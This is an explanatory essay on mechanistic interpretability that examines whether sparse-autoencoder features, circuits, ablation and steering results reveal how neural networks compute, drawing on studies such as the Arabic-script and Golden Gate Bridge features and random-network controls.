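# Do interpretable features reveal how neural networks compute?

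## What are features and circuits, and what are they supposed to reveal?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but nobody writes the algorithm it ends up carrying out. That algorithm results from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, but none is labeled with what it does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

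A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity, active on some inputs and inactive on most, that a person may be able to describe. For example, one feature is active when the text has an apostrophe, and another when a picture has a curved edge. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Many researchers hope to find the features, trace how they connect, and so recover the steps of the computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The paper defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to use the knowledge for another practical purpose, such as controlling the network.

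### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they vary with the input. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

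Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and two kinds of component contribute to it.

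Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the other tokens it can attend to, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the stream. If a sentence opens with the name "Maria" and ends twenty words later with "gave it back to", attention brings the name to the final position, where the network uses it to predict the next word.

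MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. If h is the vector at that position, the layer adds

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets that training also sets, and σ is the nonlinear function. The numbers that come out of σ are the activations of the layer's neurons. After the last layer, one more table of weights converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

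Since every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier components. This makes the contributions easy to separate in principle, but it also makes the stream crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

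### Concepts as directions

A vector of two numbers is a point on a plane, and one of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space defines a fixed way of combining the vector's numbers into one. Projecting an activation vector onto a direction of length 1 gives this single number, which measures how far the vector extends in that direction.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a fixed direction, the concept's strength to the distance along that direction, and a combination of concepts to the sum of their vectors. The best-known example comes from the vectors that older language systems assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. In *Understanding AI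 from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, from a strong version, that all of them do. The weak version has good support, but there are known counterexamples to the strong one.

Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but others respond to several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and calls such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates in the residual stream to be meaningful, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the network's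 behavior unchanged.

### Superposition

One proposed reason for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three if they may overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case.

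Suppose three features have directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, each of length 1 and 120 degrees from the other two. The projection of any one direction onto another is then the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is w₁, and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly the strengths of the three features. This also works if the first feature is active at any other positive strength.

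If the first and second features are both active at strength 1, the vector is w₁ + w₂. Its projection onto w₁ is 1 − ½ = ½, and its projection onto w₂ is also ½. Its projection onto w₃ is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The readout identifies the right two features but gives each half its true strength. If all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no readout could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

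With two active features, though, the error comes from the readout. A more sophisticated procedure could solve for both strengths exactly, given that at most two features are active. A vector can therefore contain information that a simple readout doesn't recover accurately, and a network's own layers are closer to the simple readout.

The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about three inputs in ten thousand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them on the other side. With five features that were always active and a layer of two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest.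 When the features were sparse, the network kept more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. Networks without the ReLU never did this, however sparse the features were. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best layout is the triangle in the example.

These were toy models, and the researchers thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it on their own, because they can also occur without superposition. For example, if two features have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features.

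### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To find the overlapping directions in which a network may store features, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. They run the original network over a large body of text, collect its activation vectors at one place, such as an MLP layer, and train the SAE on those vectors.

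The SAE has two halves. For each feature i, the encoder computes an activity fᵢ from the activation vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ out of those activities:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here eᵢ is the list of weights by which the encoder detects feature i, the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and cᵢ is an offset for that feature. The vector b is a common offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder puts back. The direction of feature i is dᵢ, a vector of length 1, and n is the number of features in the dictionary, the full set that one training run produces. Training adjusts every e, c, d and b to make the following loss small, averaged over all the collected vectors:

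L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. The researcher picks a positive number λ to set how heavily this penalty counts. The penalty uses total activity because the number of active features, though closer to the aim, changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to compensate. The penalty also pushes the activity of real features below its proper value. Newer designs avoid this, for instance by keeping only the k largest activities and setting the rest to zero.

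In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion data points. They preferred the SAE to stronger mathematical methods partly because its encoder, a weighted sum followed by ReLU, is only about as powerful as an MLP layer. A stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

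The loss does not measure whether a person could describe a feature or what the later layers do with it, so both must be tested separately. The word "feature" blurs this a little, because people use it both for what the network represents and for what the SAE has learned. Sharkey and colleagues call the SAE's directions "latents" to distinguish the two. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features across models as a hint that features have some existence beyond a single model.

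### Ablation and steering

To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers change its activity and let the rest of the network run on. In terms of the SAE, they replace the activation vector x by

x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

where v is the activity they want feature i to have. Setting v to zero removes the feature, which is a case of ablation: taking out or neutralising a part of a network to see what changes. Setting v higher or lower than its natural value, to see how the output shifts, is steering. A related technique, activation patching, takes v from a run on a different input.

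Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give a small example of ablation in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. One of their features is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it, the score for the token "s" fell most, as one would expect if the feature helps the network continue "let'" to "let's". The removal lowered about 12,000 scores in total, though, and the paper's chart leaves out changes smaller than 0.1.

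### Circuits and the claims of "Zoom In"

Circuits are meant to explain what a network does with a part, whereas an ablation shows only that the part matters. A good example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights that connect simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer to these neurons. Each pair of neurons has a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the strong positive weights in the grid form a curve, so each short piece of curve that lies along the larger one increases the later neuron's activation. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce it. The team then set weights by hand according to this account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

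They drew three general claims from cases like this. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which they named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They added that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits.

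The essay calls all this "deliberately speculative", and it supports some claims better than others. It offers seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, including synthetic test images, rotated photographs and the hand-set weights. It describes its evidence for universality as only anecdotal, chiefly that curve detectors and a few other simple features also turned up in AlexNet, VGG19 and other vision models. Barez and colleagues judged that by 2026 there was decent evidence that different networks arrive at similar algorithms, but much shakier evidence that they share the same internal representations.

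Circuits were also easier to trace in InceptionV1 because its curve detectors were single neurons, so researchers could read the connections between them from the weights. SAE features are not units of the network, and linking them takes further tools, such as transcoders (auxiliary networks that predict a layer's output from its input using sparse features) and the attribution graphs that researchers draw with them.

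### Six claims that are easy to run together

A report of an interpretable feature can suggest a good deal more than its evidence supports. At least six different claims are in play:

1. A person can describe when the feature is active.
2. The feature reflects something the network learned.
3. The network uses the feature.
4. The feature's connections to other parts explain one output.
5. That explanation holds on other inputs.
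6. Such explanations add up to an account of the whole network.

Each claim is more ambitious than the one above it, and evidence for one does not establish the next. A later claim does not always imply the earlier ones, since a network may well use a direction that people have no words for. Other researchers divide such claims differently. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can recover information about it" to "the account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what occurs together, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different. They complain that interpretability papers often describe evidence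 from the lowest step in the language of the higher ones.

A good description of a feature is the weakest kind of evidence about how a network computes. It distinguishes the texts that activate the feature from those that don't, but it doesn't show where the pattern came from. An SAE might pick up regularities in the text that the network never learned. Some data support this concern. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

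Something the network did learn may still play no part in a given behaviour. Suppose that the activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may have computed some other concept that influences both these activations and the refusal. The activations would then reliably predict refusal without causing it. Intervening on them can show whether they cause it, and researchers have found directions that accurately predict a property but then failed to steer the model with them.

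If the chatbot stops refusing after the intervention, that shows only that this edit has an effect on those prompts. To explain even one refusal, we would also need to know which later parts of the network responded to the feature and what they combined it with. We can't learn this from the SAE alone because, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, it decomposes the activations, while the weights and nonlinearities that act on them do the computing.

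A traced path from input to output would explain how the model computes its response to one prompt. If the model refuses a request, it might refuse a differently worded version by another path. Some circuits that seemed sound on the prompts used to test them have also proved unreliable on other kinds of input.

The last claim, that explanations of small parts can be combined to explain a whole model, is mostly a hope that the approach will scale. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that rigour limited their scope, because what one can prove about a handful of neurons is far less than what one wants to know about a model. They expected that, with enough effort, statements about a whole model's behaviour would break down into statements about circuits. They wrote this after spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, and said they had "only scratched the surface" of the single vision model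 they knew best.

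## What does an example of a single feature show?

The two best-known examples of SAE features come from the AI company Anthropic. One is active on Arabic script in a one-layer transformer, and the other on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in 2024. Both have good descriptions, and intervening on either one changes the output, but the evidence that the network itself relies on the feature is stronger for the Arabic feature than for the bridge feature.

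### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues picked this feature from a dictionary of 4,096 because it was easy to analyse, and they call their detailed examples "cherry-picked". Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives Arabic script its own ranges, so a program can check whether text is written in it. Writing such a program for text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder.

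The program gave each string s the score

log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

which is high if s is much more likely in Arabic-script text than in text generally. With this score the team could check the feature's specificity (when the feature is active, is the text in Arabic script?) and its sensitivity (when the text is in Arabic script, is the feature active?).

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activity exceeded 5.

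The feature did less well on sensitivity. In one set of random examples it missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active in those places. To measure specificity and sensitivity together, the team correlated the feature's activity with the program's score over 40 million tokens and got 0.74. The correlation was 0.8 for a feature active on DNA sequences, 0.55 for one on Hebrew and 0.38 for one on base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. The team attributed the low base64 figure mostly to the program, which also counted other kinds of code, so a low correlation does not always mean the feature is poor.

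The researchers then removed the feature from passages of Arabic text. This made the model worse at predicting the Arabic characters and better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts share. The effect was larger where the feature had been more active. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed activity while the model continued the text. The continuation matched their description of the feature.

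Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed this feature. The neuron whose activity correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, and at that point in the paper they were only trying to show that interpretable features exist.

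Almost all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include those on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

No simple program can decide whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations on a scale from irrelevant to a clear match. The strong activations fitted the description very well and the weak ones less so. Sensitivity, or how reliably the feature activates on texts about the bridge, was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of such texts. As a basic check, the team used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and this feature had the highest average activation each time. But an encyclopedia's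 opening sentence names its subject explicitly, so the check gives little idea of how often the feature misses a passing mention.

For the steering test, Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its maximum observed activity, and Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They regard results like this as "compelling evidence" that their descriptions match how the model uses its features. That is reasonable, because they had written the description by looking only at texts that activate the feature. Steering was therefore a new test, and a meaningless direction would hardly have passed it. However, they ran the test in conversations where the feature was otherwise inactive, at a strength far beyond anything they had seen the model reach by itself. The test shows how later layers respond when the feature is extremely active. Those layers may respond differently,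 or very little, when its activity is at an ordinary level.

### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings seem to have just one if you look only at the texts that activate them most, because the other meanings appear at lower activity. They therefore divided each feature's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the team then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. This is much better evidence about typical features than the Arabic example, although it comes from a single annotator and a one-layer model. The weaker intervals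 also fitted the descriptions less well than the strong ones.

Reading examples can miss an exception. In another one-layer transformer, a feature's top examples all pointed to a single token, an opening bracket followed by an apostrophe, as in Python code. To trace how the model computes the feature, researchers approximated the MLP layer by a linear function around one strong example. This gave them a direction at the layer's input, which they compared with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The bracket-apostrophe token scored highest, as expected, but a Hindi character also scored highly. When they ran the model on text containing that character, the feature responded to it, though less strongly.

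The final step was necessary because the approximation also produces false leads. It suggested that the word "Illustration" would contribute to the same feature through one attention head, but the word seemed to have no effect in the prompts tested.

### How language models describe features

With millions of features, people can't write the descriptions by hand. The usual procedure is to show a language model some excerpts in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. Another call to a language model then tests the description on text that the first one did not see. The research group EleutherAI compared several such tests in 2024:

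- In simulation, the model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity.
- In detection, it decides which of several whole passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the right tokens.
- In generation, it writes new passages from the description, and the score is the number that activate the feature.

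All of these treat a description as a classifier, which can be too broad or too narrow. If a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" is too broad because it includes many cases where the feature is inactive, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't". EleutherAI found that descriptions written only from the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too narrow, and that examples from the whole range of activity give better descriptions. In the generation test, passages written from a significant fraction of the descriptions did not activate the feature described.

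Bricken and colleagues used simulation, with 540 predictions per feature, and found that Claude predicted the activity of features significantly better than that of neurons. They also tested whether descriptions could be used to identify the tokens that a feature makes more likely. This worked 74% of the time for features, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. EleutherAI reports one that is active on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern. This feature makes the model more likely to output "she", "her" and related words.

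A description can also be wrong in a way that ordinary text rarely exposes. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One feature in a late layer had the automatic description "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", and so on mentions of coffins as well as coffee shops. When they gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, it continued with "coffin". When they steered the feature strongly downward, the model instead used alternatives such as "casket".

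Such a description could score well on randomly sampled text, because people write about coffee far more often than about coffins. Steering with a prompt about favourite drinks would not have exposed the mistake either, because a coffee feature and a "coff" feature should both bring up coffee. The funeral prompt exposed it because the two kinds of feature should have different effects there. The feature itself may be regular, and only its description wrong.

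Ronge and colleagues found similar cases, such as a "Morocco" feature that was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and a "climate change" feature that was active on more than 96% of all tokens. They also found a coffee feature in a middle layer that behaved much as its description suggests. It was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and steering it upward changed the favourite drink in the model's output from a margarita to coffee.

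### Correlation, effect and normal use

Separate evidence is needed to show that a feature correlates with a concept, that it affects the output, and that the network normally uses it. The Arabic feature has some evidence for all three, because the team removed it while the network was processing Arabic text, when the feature was active at its natural strength. The bridge feature has good evidence of correlation and a dramatic effect on the output, but its steering test provides much less evidence of normal use.

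A feature can correlate perfectly with a network's output without affecting it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose two numbers inside a network are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. Testing more ordinary inputs would not reveal this, because the two numbers would never differ.

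Their October 2026 paper generalises the point. Researchers often find features by scoring how closely their activity tracks some behaviour, then steer or ablate the ones with the highest scores. Let H be the network's activations, F(H) the output of interest, and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes to the activations. For small changes, the average effect is approximately

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

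Here E is the average over prompts, and ∇F is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. The paper proves that scores computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary inputs do not, in general, determine α. An intervention can push the activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary inputs, in which case the data contain no information about how the output responds. But anyone with access to the model can compute the gradient directly, with one backward pass through the network per prompt.

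Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four combinations of model and SAE. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the ablations that had one. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activity across prompts, was correct in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token, where many of the features were inactive, and the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

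In one example, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first made almost no difference. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The team chose this example after seeing the overall results, so the overall percentages are better evidence.

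At five times a feature's maximum observed activity, the gradient's estimate of the effect was off by more than half for most features, and the Golden Gate demonstration used ten times the maximum. The experiments covered one layer per model and eleven simple tasks. Even a correct estimate of an effect doesn't explain what the feature is for, which the paper calls a broader question about mechanism.

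*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) takes up that broader question by proposing rules for moving from observations to claims about mechanisms, with many of its examples from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The immediate disruption came partly from the shock to other circuits, so it was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Language models have a comparable problem. When researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model sometimes compensate, by different amounts on different inputs, so a small effect doesn't prove that the ablated part normally does nothing.

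Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. The Arabic ablation partly meets this standard, since the damage fell on Arabic characters and grew with the feature's activity. However, Hu and colleagues argue from precedents and don't test whether researchers who follow their rules produce better explanations.

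### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE features are the concepts a network works with, we might expect them to be good tools for detecting and controlling those concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with simpler methods on Gemma 2 models. It used 500 concepts at each of four layers, taken from automatically generated feature descriptions.

For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model graded responses from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The benchmark's steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

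| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat the SAE on both tasks. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. Much of the SAE's trouble with detection seems to come from the feature descriptions, since choosing features with labelled texts raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, so the detection test was not demanding. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's poor results to automatic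 descriptions, which often capture individual words and miss more abstract patterns.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on this by labelling features with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each forum, they kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and common tags, and they tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums the features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but still fell short of prompting. Because only the best matches were kept, these results are better evidence of what good SAE features can do than of what typical ones can do. The results hardly changed when they dropped the step that checked a feature's effect on the output. Correlation can evidently be useful for finding features to steer with, even if it is a poor predictor of the size or direction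 of a particular effect.

SAEs did not do much better as probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes on many classification datasets. They beat ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement.

These comparisons mainly measure usefulness. A difference in means steers better than the average SAE feature, but this doesn't prove that the network computes with differences in means. Nor does the SAEs' worse performance show that their features are absent from the computation. The benchmarks also don't measure an SAE's ability to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The simpler methods can't do this because someone has to name the concept first.

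### What a sample can show

Templeton and colleagues also inspected a random sample of 50 features by hand and found them significantly more interpretable than 50 random neurons. Suppose that all 50 features in such a sample pass some test. If a share p of the whole dictionary would fail it, the chance of drawing 50 passes in a row is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

If the share of failures is p, the chance of 50 passes out of 50 is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.058. So even after a perfect result, we can say with 95% confidence only that the share of failures is below about 6%. For n passes out of n, this limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With one failure among the 50, the limit rises to about 9%.

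The SAE with the bridge feature had about 12 million features that were active at least once in a large sample of text, so with a limit of six percent, up to 720,000 of them could fail. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, researchers would need to test about 3,000 random features without a single failure. Even then, the limit would apply only to errors the test can detect. If the test would pass a "coff" feature as a coffee feature, researchers couldn't tell from 3,000 passes how many descriptions contain that kind of mistake.

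We can't use a hand-picked example to estimate what share of features are interpretable. If only one feature in a thousand were interpretable, that dictionary would still contain 12,000 interpretable features, and anyone who searched for a good example would probably find one, just as they would if 90% were interpretable. Hand-picked failures have the same limitation. The coffin case shows that an automatic description can be wrong, but Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not representative, so we can't infer from them how many descriptions are wrong.

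## Do features belong to the network or to the method that finds them?

Even an accurately described feature may come from patterns in the text or from the SAE's training objective rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers have checked for both problems by training SAEs on untrained networks, by setting up cases where they know the right features in advance, and by comparing dictionaries that should agree.

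### SAEs on random networks

A transformer's weights are random before training, so any structure in its activations must come from the text or the network's architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained transformers to see whether the results would look any worse than those from trained ones.

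They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with several random versions. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random values that had the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else. The third was the model as its developers had saved it before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector at every position in the text, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

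Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE. The team scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which tests whether a description picks out the right tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Several standard measures of reconstruction were similar too. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

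One measure still told the networks apart: the variety of tokens that activate a feature. If a share pₜ of a feature's activity falls on token t, the entropy of the feature is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature's entropy is zero if it responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the random networks, it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. Many of them responded to one token or a handful, and such features get good scores because they are easy to describe.

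A random network can inherit these features from the text. Suppose that its input vectors have the form x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, few of them active at once, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a table of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active as before, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find them. In small experiments, passing data through a random MLP seemed to make it sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both effects but did not determine which matters more.

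They object to inferring learned computation from a high average score, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Single-token features can produce such a score, but they are a poor explanation for something like the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nothing about a random network would make the bridge's name in several languages and pictures of it share a direction.

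### Tests with a known answer

If researchers make up the features themselves, they can check whether an SAE recovers them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these data. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so it had enough capacity to represent every direction.

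When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features. One of them matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK, the fourth kind, keeps only the k largest activities and found 99.9% of the features. The team then made some features up to 20,000 times as common as others, because real features also differ widely in frequency. All four kinds explained about 71% of the variance in this test, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

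So an SAE can rebuild its data fairly well from the wrong directions. It is less clear how far this applies to real networks, where features may be easier to recover because the activations have more dimensions relative to the number needed. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, use a rule of thumb from the theory of sparse signals that recovering k active features out of n takes about k ln(n/k) dimensions. For the test's 20 active features out of 3,200, this gives about 101, and the data had 100. For 160 active features out of 73,728, the size of an SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model, it gives about 980, and the model had 2,304. However, the made-up features were independent of one another, and the correlations between real ones probably make them harder to separate.

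The real model was Gemma 2 2B. Nobody knows its true features, so Korznikov and colleagues restricted what some SAEs could learn and checked whether their scores fell. In some, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. In others, they froze the encoder's weights, so chance determined what kind of input each feature responds to. In a milder version, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity with the starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above.

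In the main comparison, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to detect a concept such as a profession or a programming language. The two kinds scored about the same on a test of editing, 0.73 against 0.72. That test swaps features between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

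But mainly the mild version performed about as well as fully trained SAEs. Freezing the decoder or encoder lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to about 0.6 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.63. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The mild version also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. We therefore can't use these scores to tell whether an SAE has found exactly the right directions, but they do fall when it learns much less.

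Detecting a concept with a single feature looks like weaker evidence, because an SAE with random directions could match a normal one at this task. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a small language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could contribute at each position. Each neuron added its own fixed vector to the residual stream, so the correct decomposition of the layer's output was known. It was always a sum of eight of these vectors, which is the form an SAE assumes. The neurons were also easy to interpret, scoring 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary transformer that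 predicted text about equally well.

The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these layers, each with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time. For each neuron, they measured the cosine similarity to the closest learned direction, then averaged over neurons. The average was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. Random directions would average roughly 0.24, since each neuron is matched to the closest of 8,192 candidates. The SAE therefore did better than chance but was far from recovering the neurons.

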